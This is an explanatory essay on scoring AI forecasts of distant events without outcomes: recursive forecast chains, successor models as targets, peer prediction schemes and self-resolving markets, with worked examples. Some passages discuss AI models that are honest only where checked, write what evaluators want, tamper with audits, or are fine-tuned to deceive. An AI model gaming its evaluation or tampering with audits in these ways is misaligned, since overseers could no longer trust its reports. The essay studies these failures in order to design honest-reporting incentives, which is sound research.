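If rewards influence a model only when they arrive within a month, a chain from now until the fusion question resolves needs about 410 links. The optimistic model's forecast, as described above, would reach 100% under the Brier score in fewer than 100 links, even for an event with a real probability of 1%. Under the log score, its forecast for that event would reach about 97% after all 410 links.

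A developer who trains the model for a year would see only the first dozen links, each of which rewards agreement between one forecast and the next. Training on those links would reduce the visible drift, but it wouldn't show whether the forecasts had settled on a good estimate. It could also reinforce a bad habit, because a model that expects its next forecast to show the growing conviction that He and colleagues measured scores best by expressing more conviction now.

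The backward argument for honesty could still work on a model that reasons about the whole chain, but only if the model believes that someone will keep the scheme going until 2061. If it gives the scheme a 98% chance of surviving each year, the chance of lasting 34 years is about 50%. Arun's example lasts three months, and the post recommends the method mainly for events that resolve well before developers could lose control of the reward.

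The idea of a chain for very distant questions predates Arun's post. In the comments on *higher order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person suggested a series of yearly markets on a question about 2050, each predicting the next year's forecast. Another replied that ordinary trading already does this if a market is busy, since people can buy now and sell next week. In a market with few traders, they have no strong reason to expect the next forecast to match the real probability, so a series of markets would not help. A developer can avoid the shortage of traders by making the model answer at every date, but there must still be a reason to expect the next answer to be right.

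### Practising on questions that have already resolved

A developer could build complete chains from the recent past. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) has a suitable example. The model sees news up to 15 January 2026 and forecasts whether the US government will announce before 1 March that it is ending or suspending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports. The paper scores this forecast directly against the outcome. Adding news snapshots from 1 and 15 February would turn the question into a three-link chain, which the developer could train on backwards, as Sutton recommends.

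One reader of Arun's proposal asked why anyone would use the chain when outcomes like these are immediately available. A reply pointed to the training that Mantic described for Thinking Machines, but doubted that it settled anything about models that seek only quick rewards. For resolved questions, the chain's main advantage is less noise. The larger potential benefit is that the model might learn to treat "what will I say next month?" as a question about the world, and continue to do so when the outcome is decades away. But Requiem learned to be honest only about the forecasts its developer could check, and a model could similarly learn to be honest only in chains that end soon.

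A developer could test this with fairly few resources. Chains shorter than three months would end in real outcomes, while forecasts in longer chains would be scored only against the model's later forecasts. The developer would hold back the longer chains' outcomes, then use them to check whether those chains' forecasts had improved too.

Nobody seems to have published a test of recursive forecasting, either by explaining the scheme to a model or by training on it. The closest experiment is in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which trains a predictor to estimate, at each moment of a robot's task, whether the robot will succeed, using the predictor's own later estimates as targets. It predicted failures better than an earlier method that used the same inputs. However, the training data included the real result of every task, so this is evidence only for anchored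 chains.

### Using a more capable successor as the target

A later forecast can be better because it draws on new evidence or because a better model makes it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests using later model forecasts as labels when a question has neither an outcome nor a market price. A forecast made a year later reflects a year of news, so it can add information that the model's present forecast can't add as a label for itself. The proposal also covers questions that may never resolve cleanly, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. The paper warns that an inaccurate model's later forecasts may be too noisy to use.

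Suppose a successor in 2028 lowers the fusion forecast from 0.30 to 0.05 because it understands the engineering better. Its forecast is a better training target than the old model's forecast updated with two more years of news. But by then the developer can use the successor's forecast directly, so training the old model to match it gains little. Comparing the two models' forecasts would be more useful for showing where a family of models tends to go wrong. The successor may also share its predecessor's mistakes if both learned from similar text, or it may, like Requiem, try hard only on short-range questions.

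Within a single training run, a target that changes slowly may be preferable. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) trains models to predict the time until an event, using their own later predictions as part of the target. Results were consistently better when those predictions came from a delayed copy of the model rather than the current version, presumably because a target that moves with every update is harder to learn from. This is not a reason to avoid using better successor models to score forecasts.

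### Whether the model believes the promise

The scheme gives a model an incentive only if it believes that the promised scoring will happen. Arun warns that a model which suspects an evaluation may instead write whatever looks good by the immediate standard it expects. Suppose the model expects its next forecast to be 0.05 but thinks a grader today would prefer 0.30. If it gives the promise a probability of c, and expects a squared penalty in either case, its best report is

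0.05c + 0.30(1 − c).

At c = 0.8 the best report is 0.10, double the model's real estimate of 0.05. If the model instead expects no reward when the promise fails, 0.05 remains the best report for any c above zero. This fits Arun's remark that rewarding the model only some of the time might work almost as well. Doubt about the promise is most harmful when the model believes that someone will judge its answer in another way.

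Arun's remedy is for developers to build a record of keeping their commitments to AI systems, which they may also want for other reasons, such as making deals with models that have their own goals. A record of keeping monthly promises would be evidence that developers will score the monthly links in a chain, but much weaker evidence that anyone will score the last link in 2061.

Arun also advises against training another AI to maximise the chain's forecasts, such as a forecast of whether that AI will look misaligned in a later audit. The second AI could learn to tamper with the audit instead of behaving well. A forecast that developers only read creates less incentive to tamper, although it can still influence events.

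Another reader objected that myopia is useful for safety precisely because a myopic system doesn't plan far ahead, and that chaining its forecasts creates a less myopic system. Using the chain only to answer questions limits that danger but doesn't remove it, since anyone who has good long-range forecasts can use them to plan.

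## Peer prediction: scoring forecasters against one another

A developer with several forecasters can score them against one another immediately, without a market, a later forecast or an outcome. This is called peer prediction, and the forecaster whose answer stands in for the outcome is called the reference forecaster. The main difficulty is that a forecaster rewarded for matching its peers has a reason to leave out information that only it has.

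### Payment for agreement

The simplest scheme rewards two people for giving similar answers. In the ESP game, an online game from 2004, two players who can't communicate see the same picture and type words that describe it. They score when both type the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2014) point out in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that a player who recognises a woodcock may do better by typing "bird", since the other player may not know the species.

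The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose two forecasters are penalised by the squared difference between their reports. Both start at 50% for an event, and each privately sees a piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. A forecaster with favourable evidence should believe 80%, but there is only a 68% chance that the other forecaster's evidence is favourable too (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An honest peer would report 80% with probability 0.68 and 20% otherwise, which averages about 61%, so the forecaster does best by reporting 61%. But the peer can reason in the same way, and each further round of guessing moves the best answer closer to 50%, as in Keynes's beauty contest.

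Waggoner and Chen prove that when the question asks for an average, this reasoning always ends at the answer implied by common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if both forecasters know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Giving that answer is also an equilibrium, meaning neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own strategy. For fusion in 2060, common knowledge might include the published energy statistics and the best-known expert surveys, but not an original analysis of engineering costs.

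If the question asks for the most likely answer instead of an average, both forecasters can give an answer that both know is wrong. The table adapts an example from Waggoner and Chen, in which two forecasters each earn $1 if they give the same yes-or-no answer.

| Scenario | Probability | Does the event happen? | Forecaster 1 knows | Forecaster 2 knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Yes | It is A | It is A or B |
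| B | 35% | No | It is B or C | It is A or B |
| C | 25% | No | It is B or C | It is C |

If forecaster 2 is honest, it says "yes" in scenarios A and B, because A is more likely than B, and "no" in C. When forecaster 1 knows that the scenario is B or C, the honest answer is "no". But B is more likely than C, and forecaster 2 says "yes" in B, so forecaster 1 earns more on average by saying "yes". Forecaster 1 then says "yes" in every scenario, and forecaster 2 does best by doing the same. As a result, both say "yes" in scenario C even though they know that the event won't happen.

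Paying forecasters for agreement also creates equilibria in which their answers contain no information. If a forecaster expects every peer to say 50%, its own best answer is 50%, whatever its evidence. Waggoner and Chen call these equilibria uninformative and show that nearly every scheme without access to the truth has at least one. This is because, when nobody uses evidence, the payment rule defines a game in which each player picks an answer, and such games almost always have an equilibrium.

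A peer prediction scheme provably cannot guarantee a strict incentive to reveal more than common knowledge unless it makes assumptions about who knows what. Schemes that try to collect private evidence therefore differ mainly in what they assume.

### Scoring how well a report predicts a peer's report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes paying people based on how well their reports predict another person's, not on whether the two match. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low, so the overall chance of a good experience is 65%.

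A buyer who has a bad experience should think the quality is probably low, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. Paying her for agreement would therefore lead her to report a good experience. Miller and colleagues instead have the scoring program turn her report into a probability for the reference buyer's report, then score that probability with a proper scoring rule. The table shows her expected penalties under the log score, where lower is better.

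| Report after a bad experience | Implied chance that the reference buyer reports "good" | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (honest) | 54% | 0.69 |
| Good | 71% | 0.75 |

If the buyer reports "good", the program predicts 71%, which she knows is too high. An honest report makes it predict exactly what she believes, which is what a proper scoring rule rewards. She doesn't have to do the calculation herself, but she has to trust the program's.

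For the scheme to work, buyers must start with the same beliefs about the product's quality, and the program must be given those beliefs and how often each level of quality produces each experience. Given the product's quality, one buyer's experience must be independent of another's. Different experiences must lead to different predictions about the next buyer, and each buyer must expect the reference buyer to report honestly.

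Without that last assumption, the uninformative equilibria return, and buyers score better in one of them than they do by reporting honestly. If all buyers always report "good", the program predicts "good" with 71% confidence and is always right, so each buyer's penalty is −log 0.71 = 0.34, compared with an average of about 0.63 for honest buyers. A group of models trained on this reward could therefore drift towards always reporting "good", which would improve their scores but make their reports useless.

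The method is harder to apply to the fusion question than to products. The developer would have to know how strongly an argument about, say, the cost of superconducting magnets predicts what another forecaster will report. Resolved questions could supply those statistics for short-term forecasts, but no comparable records exist for forecasts 35 years ahead. The method also collects evidence rather than probabilities, so someone still has to turn the reports into a forecast.

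### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the scoring program to know people's starting beliefs. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer then scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. The information score for answer k is

log (x̄ₖ / ȳₖ),

where x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. A second score, Σ x̄ₖ log(yₖ / x̄ₖ), rewards each person for predicting the shares accurately, where yₖ is that person's own prediction. It is highest, at zero, when the predictions are exactly right.

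Suppose the product from the previous example is of low quality and a large group tries it. Then 55% have a bad experience. They predict that 46% of the group will report a bad experience, while people who had a good experience predict only 29%.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share (geometric mean) | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 55% | 37% | +0.38 |
| Good | 45% | 61% | −0.30 |

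The score works because people's own experience affects what they expect others to have experienced. Someone who had a bad experience expects bad experiences to be more common than someone who had a good one does. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how common her answer is, even if she thinks most people will disagree with her. Before she knows the quality, her expected information score is +0.15 for answering "bad" and −0.19 for answering "good".

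Honest answers are therefore best even for people who believe they are in the minority. Prelec claims that the method removes all bias in favour of consensus, which is about as direct an answer to the consensus problem as one could hope for from a scheme that never uses an outcome. The method still assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, that the group is large, that people's evidence is independent given the facts, and that the others answer honestly and predict rationally.

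But an honest answer can be wrong. If everyone in the group has read the same overoptimistic reports about fusion, the truth serum gives them a reason to state the resulting opinions sincerely. Their shared mistake can score well because the method rewards answers that are surprisingly common, whether or not they are correct.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 peer prediction schemes and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. The main problem is that people don't understand how their answers affect their pay, so the incentives have little effect. Simpler schemes have done better. Lehmann describes a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues in which scoring people against a proxy, such as the group's average, improved their forecasts of unlikely events about as much as scoring them on outcomes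 did.

The complexity of peer prediction may matter less for language models, because a training algorithm can apply a reward that the model doesn't understand. But the theory shows only that honesty is the best response to honest peers, so training could still lead to an uninformative equilibrium instead of the honest one.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a scheme that is easy to explain to forecasters. The organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Payment comes soon after the forecasts, which also helps with questions about global catastrophes because, as Lehmann notes, a reward that arrives after a catastrophe gives forecasters little incentive.

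Peer prediction appears to pay forecasters for agreeing with one another, an obvious objection that Karger and colleagues discuss. For example, Anna, Bob and Charlie might be asked to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and all three win a large prize if their answers match. Each of these answers is an equilibrium, including zero.

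Now suppose that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know one of the others does, though not necessarily which one. If they answer zero, they won't match her and will win nothing. As long as everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same number, and the prize is worth the effort, the only remaining equilibrium is for all three to do the work.

This argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize. The scheme that Karger and colleagues recommend for actual use bases the prize on the squared distance from the other group's median, and one person usually has little effect on a median. If eleven members of a twelve-person group answer zero, the median is zero whatever Anna says. Forecasters in the other group who care only about the prize should then answer zero too. The lazy equilibrium would disappear only if they believed that about half of Anna's group works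 hard. That may be a reasonable belief about people chosen for their records, but it is a stronger assumption than the one in the example.

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which each forecaster wants to be close to the truth, with weight α, and close to the other forecasters' average, with weight π, which represents the prize. The forecaster's best report is a weighted average of their estimate of the truth and what they expect others to say. In the model these two numbers are equal, so honesty is best, and a larger prize only encourages more effort.

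They are the same because the model assumes that forecasters have no shared starting estimate. In reality, some public information is nearly always available. In the earlier example about the cost of fusion electricity, a public estimate of $100 and an equally precise private estimate of $60 gave a best estimate of $80. If everyone reports in the same way, the weight on private evidence is αw / (α + π(1 − w)), where w is the weight it should get, here 0.5.

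| Weight on the prize, relative to the truth | Report |
|---|---|
| 0 | $80.00 |
| 1 | $86.67 |
| 9 | $96.36 |
| Very large | Close to $100 |

With effort held fixed, a larger prize therefore pulls reports towards what everybody already knows. This matters more for AI systems than for people. Human forecasters with good reputations presumably want to be right even when nobody can check, but a model trained only on this reward has no such motive unless earlier training provided one.

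To encourage forecasters to use private information, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they find. Suppose a forecaster has read a useful article in an uncommon language, and each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should use the article. They admit that the scheme isn't "knave-proof", and deliberate collusion between forecasters is another problem.

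### Does reciprocal scoring produce accurate forecasts?

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, less than four weeks away, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group competed to forecast the outcomes most accurately. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third, a control group, knew that nobody would score its answers. Five people in each group won $100, with the control group's winners chosen by lot.

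The table shows the median errors, measured relative to the control group's average error and in units of its standard deviation. Lower is better. The control group's own median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised its average.

| Condition | People | Error of central forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
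| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40 for the difference), and both clearly beat the control condition. On the second measure, which covered each person's estimates of the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (p = 0.03). That deficit is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome, which gives better scores to people who put all five numbers close together, even if they are overconfident. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the typical range was about 65,000 to 197,000 under reciprocal scoring and 74,000 to 158,000 under outcome scoring, so some of the deficit may reflect more cautious ranges instead of worse forecasts.

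A prize for the top five is also not a proper scoring rule. In a field of more than 400, someone who honestly gives the same forecast as most others has little chance of finishing in the top five. An unusual forecast may be further from the truth on average but win more often. The study compared two contests, neither of which strictly rewarded honesty. It shows that trying to match experts and trying to match reality lead to similar forecasts at short range, and that people try about as hard at both. The time they spent supports the finding about effort, with a median of 44 minutes under reciprocal scoring, 41 under outcome scoring and 37 in the control group.

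The biggest obstacle to applying the result to distant questions is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. For a question about 2060, nobody could pay the panel for accuracy until the outcome was known. Lehmann points out that rewarding the panel this way also differs from the core idea of two groups predicting each other, and that participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth.

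The second study did have two groups predict each other. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next, and how that number would change under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies. These effects can never be observed directly, because no one can see the death toll both with and without a given policy. This time everyone could earn a bonus, which depended on the squared distance between their estimates and the other team's median.

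The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both expected the most from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which would prevent over 40,000 deaths according to the pooled forecasts. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, though the real orders were often less strict than the one in the question.

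Only the teams' forecasts of total deaths can be checked against an outcome, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was 110,212, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two careful teams can agree closely and still make the same large mistake, and under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who foresaw the higher toll would have lost money by reporting it.

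In an anonymous survey, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, with an average difference of about 15%.

### Peer scores as a supplement to outcomes

A developer could use peer scores for quick feedback and still base the main reward on the outcome once it is known. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, tested this combination on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For a week in October 2018, 891 workers forecast 18 events in sport, politics, the economy and entertainment, and could update their forecasts at any time.

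Their peer score used a method called correlated agreement. A worker earns a point for agreeing with a peer on the same question, and loses a point if their answers to two different questions agree. Workers gain nothing by all answering 50% every time, because their answers also agree across questions and the score is 1 − 1 = 0. To decide which pairs of probabilities count as agreement, the researchers divided the probabilities into ten ranges and used data from the Good Judgment Project. They averaged each score over 100 peers to reduce noise.

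Workers in all four groups could expect to earn about 4 cents per question per day. The table shows the average score of their final forecasts and the score of a combined forecast from the 75 most active workers in each group. The score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better.

| What workers received | Workers | Average final score | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on outcomes | 207 | 0.725 | 0.872 |
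| Daily payment on peer scores | 220 | 0.720 | 0.834 |
| Payment on outcomes, daily peer ranking | 238 | 0.726 | 0.891 |
| Half of each payment | 226 | 0.717 | 0.851 |

Daily peer payments led workers to return more often, make more updates and change their forecasts by more than workers paid only on outcomes. The ranking, which showed workers which quarter of the group they were in, led them to return less often overall, but the 75 most active workers made more updates.

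The extra activity did not clearly improve accuracy, as the averages in the table don't differ significantly. On easy questions, peer payments made the combined forecasts worse under some methods of combining them, perhaps because those questions needed few updates and being paid daily encouraged people to keep changing their answers. Mandal and colleagues recommend the ranking and expect it to do better over longer periods, but their one-week experiment was too short to test that. The benefit they did find is also of little use for training AI systems, because a language model answers every time someone runs it, without needing an incentive.

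### Shared errors among language models

A developer can easily assemble a panel of language models by running the same model as many times as needed. But the theory of peer prediction assumes that forecasters' evidence is independent given the facts, and copies of a model share everything it learned in training. In the earlier example, the chance that 50 independent people all miss the article in an uncommon language is 0.5%. If 50 copies of a model either all find it or all miss it, the chance that they miss it is 90%.

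Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set with more answer options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

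Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. This is a bad sign for peer scoring, because the models a developer would most want on a panel are the least independent.

Even models with nothing in common would share wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes much of the overlap to such tempting options. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting could not identify which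 one. The reason for the overlap matters little for peer scoring, which rewards agreement on a tempting mistake as much as agreement on a correct answer.

Averaging over more models doesn't solve this. The title of *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a study cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), describes the problem. By the formula given earlier for correlated questions, nine judges whose errors have a correlation of about 0.44 are only as informative as two independent ones.

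Correlated agreement, the method that Mandal and colleagues used, doesn't reward models for giving the same answer to every question, but it still rewards them for sharing a habit. Suppose half of all questions are about technology, and half of all the events happen. Honest models have independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, so they agree on the same question 68% of the time and on different questions 50% of the time. Their average score is the difference, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Now suppose every model ignores its evidence and says "yes" to technology questions and "no" to all others. The models always agree on the same question and agree half the time on different ones, so their average score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. That is nearly three times the honest models' score, even though a question's topic may have no bearing on whether the event happens.

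Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when one model judged the others by comparing their answers with its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. A forecaster that is better than its reference forecaster would likewise be underrated.

All these measurements come from questions with known answers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for forecasts, where models also read much of the same news.

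### Training language models by peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, trained language models with a reward that compares their answers with one another. One model's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, both before and after it sees the source's answer. The source's reward is

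log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

A model receives a reward if its answer helps the expert predict another model's answer. If all models gave the same empty answer and the expert knew this, seeing one answer would not help it predict another, so the reward would be zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof assumes that all the models start from the same beliefs. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups, where honesty is approximately an equilibrium. Both theorems also require experts to report their probabilities honestly. The scheme includes a reward for honest reporting, but the researchers did not use it in their experiments.

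For the training experiment, they first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer score. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in subjects from mathematics to law, and the training never used the correct answers. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Even so, the training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

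How closely peer scores tracked accuracy depended heavily on the subject. Across topics within a field, the correlation between a model's average peer score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher peer scores went with lower accuracy. Forecasts about energy markets or wars probably resemble general knowledge more than mathematics, where a correct line of reasoning makes other answers easier to predict.

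The results also depended on the choice of expert. The correlation between peer scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source's answer, which makes the difference between an honest source and a deceptive one clearer. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose a suitable expert.

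The method can also fail when most of the models are wrong in the same way. In one test, the researchers told one, two or three of four participants to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest participants scored better when one participant was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored better when there were two or three of them. With a much smaller expert, the honest participants still scored better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were deceptive. These models were deceiving on purpose, but a mistake that most models share because they learned from similar text could have the same effect.

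The training recovered knowledge that the model had before the researchers taught it to deceive. It had little effect on ordinary Llama models, which had not been taught to deceive. If a model privately estimates a probability of 0.05 for fusion in 2060 but answers 0.30, peer prediction might lead it to report 0.05, provided most of its peers answer honestly. But if all the models believe 0.30 because they learned from the same hopeful articles, their answers will predict one another well, and the reward will give them no reason to look for the mistake.

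## Self-resolving markets: scoring against a better-informed later forecaster

Paying a forecaster for agreeing with a reference forecaster gives it a reason to leave out what only it knows. That reason mostly disappears if the reference forecaster reports later, sees the earlier report and has plenty of other evidence. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market around this idea in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Forecasters report one after another, and the last report determines what most of them earn, so the market can pay out even if nobody ever learns the outcome.

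### How the market works

Suppose a market on fusion in 2060 opens at 0.50. It then runs as follows:

1. The first forecaster combines the opening forecast with its own evidence and reports a probability.
2. Each later forecaster sees all the earlier reports, adds its own evidence and reports once.
3. After every report, the market stops with a small probability α.
4. The last forecaster before the stop becomes the reference forecaster. The market pays everyone who reported at least k places earlier by comparing their reports with the last one, and pays the last k forecasters a flat fee.

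If the forecast was p before a forecaster's turn, q after it and r at the end, the payment is

r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This payment is the amount by which the forecaster improved the market's cross-entropy score against the last report. A forecaster who moves the market from 0.50 to 0.60 earns 0.061 if it ends at 0.70 and loses 0.102 if it ends at 0.30. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so the uninformative equilibria of other peer prediction schemes are unattractive here. The intermediate forecasts cancel in the total, as they do in mark-to-market schemes, so a market that opens at 0.50 can't pay out more than log 2, or about 0.69, plus the flat fees.

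The reference forecaster gets a flat fee, so it has no financial incentive to be honest, but because the market stops at random, no forecaster knows it will be the last. With α = 1/102, the market lasts 102 reports on average. If k is 52, each forecaster has about a 60% chance of being paid by the formula.

### Misleading the reference forecaster

Because the reference forecaster sees the earlier reports, an early forecaster can try to deceive it. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market stands at 0.50 and a forecaster's evidence can justify only two reports, 0.49 or 0.99, and in fact justifies 0.49. An honest report barely moves the market, so the forecaster earns about 0.0002. The forecaster could instead lie and report 0.99. If the next forecaster is the last to report, believes the lie and has almost no evidence of its own, the market ends at about 0.99 and the first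 forecaster earns 0.64.

The lie becomes unprofitable once later forecasters have good evidence. The table shows what it earns on average if all later forecasters believe the false report and each independently has evidence that points toward the true outcome 80% of the time.

| Later forecasters | Expected payment for the lie |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.64 |
| 1 | +0.59 |
| 3 | +0.16 |
| 5 | −0.43 |
| 10 | −1.26 |
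| Enough to settle the question | −1.66 |

The last forecast depends more and more on the truth and less on the early forecaster's report. The lie then fails in the 51% of cases when the event won't happen, and a confident mistake gets a very poor log score.

### Hedging towards the shared starting estimate

A developer could prevent such deception by hiding the report from the reference forecaster, for example by running two separate markets on the same question and scoring each against the other. But forecasters would then again have a reason to hedge towards the shared starting estimate, like the earlier forecaster that believed 80% but did best by reporting 61%.

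Giving the reference forecaster more evidence also solves this problem. In that example, the best report rises to 70% if the reference forecaster has three pieces of evidence instead of one, and to 78% if it has ten. Srinivasan and colleagues still prefer a single market, because two separate markets would each collect only half of the evidence.

### How many later forecasters are enough

Call the distortion the difference between a forecaster's own probability and the last report it expects on average. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, whatever the forecaster reports, the distortion is at most

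¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)ᵏ,

where k is the number of later pieces of evidence that the reference forecaster can use and the early forecaster can't see.

The number η is the lowest probability that any possible piece of evidence has, whether or not the event will happen. It limits how much any one piece of evidence can change the odds. With η = 0.1, the limit is a factor of 9.

δ is the minimum that each forecaster's evidence must reveal about the outcome. It is 0 if the evidence is equally likely whether the outcome is yes or no, and 1 if the evidence always settles the question. It equals 1 minus the sum of √(P(x | yes) × P(x | no)) over all pieces of evidence x. A clue that points the right way 72% of the time has a δ of 0.1.

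With δ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 9 − 0.11 = 8.89, and a quarter of that is 2.22. To keep the distortion below 0.01, k must satisfy 2.22 × 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.01, which gives

k ≥ ln(222.2) / 0.105 = 51.3.

The market therefore needs 52 later forecasters. That number depends mostly on δ, as the next table shows for the same η and tolerated distortion.

| δ | How often a yes-or-no clue is right | Later forecasters needed |
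|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80% | 25 |
| 0.10 | 72% | 52 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 106 |
| 0.01 | 57% | 538 |

Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises k only from 52 to 75, and tolerating a distortion of only 0.001 raises it to 74.

A small distortion leaves a small incentive to misreport. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that a larger k can make honesty strictly best, because later forecasters can ignore a report that no possible evidence would justify. A dishonest forecaster then can't just shade its report slightly and has to report as if it had seen different evidence. If the two most similar pieces of evidence differ by about 10% in their effect on the odds, the required k rises to 98. Real evidence comes in almost every strength, so approximate honesty is probably the most a developer could expect.

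### The assumptions for a question about 2060

The proofs assume that all forecasters start from the same beliefs, update them perfectly and care only about their expected payment. Each must also be able to infer the evidence behind earlier reports. Copies of one language model come closer to sharing the same starting beliefs than people do. But the theorem doesn't require those beliefs to be accurate, so a mistake that all the copies share will probably remain in the last forecast, even if every report is honest. Models from different companies may start from different beliefs, like Anne and Bob in the study by Kartik and colleagues, and honesty is then no longer guaranteed to earn the highest expected payment.

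Forecasters' evidence must also be independent given the outcome. Researchers have proved that ordinary prediction markets are truthful under the same condition, but it is hard to meet with language models because they share so many errors. A developer could give one model papers on superconducting magnets, another the history of nuclear construction and a third forecasts of electricity demand. Even then, all three sources might depend on how fast the world economy grows. As a rough guide, the formula given earlier for correlated questions implies that 52 pieces of evidence with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 8.5 independent ones.

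The easiest assumption to overlook is that each forecaster adds a minimum amount of information. A copy of the same model that reads the same articles may give a different answer because of random sampling, but it adds no evidence about fusion. Its δ is zero, so no value of k is large enough.

### When all the forecasters report this year

If all the reports arrive within a year, later forecasters don't have years of extra news, so they can learn more only by looking elsewhere or analysing the available evidence better. A developer can partly arrange this by giving later models different documents, more time to reason or better tools. But the calculation for k = 52 assumes far more evidence than anyone has about 2060. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and 52 forecasters each have an independent clue that is right 72% of the time. Their pooled forecast would favour the wrong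 side less than 0.3% of the time.

The scheme might still work in a weaker form, though Srinivasan and colleagues don't prove this. Suppose this year's evidence bears only on whether one reactor design is sound. If it is, fusion has a 0.50 chance of reaching 1% of electricity in 2060, and otherwise a 0.05 chance. With enough evidence about the design, the market will end near 0.50 or 0.05 whatever an early forecaster reports. A forecaster who thinks the design is 40% likely to be sound expects the last report to average 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23, which is also its own probability for fusion. The reward then favours the best estimate that this year's evidence allows, but it can't correct a mistake that all the forecasters make about what a sound design implies for fusion.

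Spreading the reports over time would add new evidence but bring back the delay. With one report a year, a forecaster in 2026 would wait until 2078 for the 52nd report after theirs, 17 years after the question resolves. Ten reports a year would shorten the wait to just over five years, but forecasters in the same year would have seen mostly the same news.

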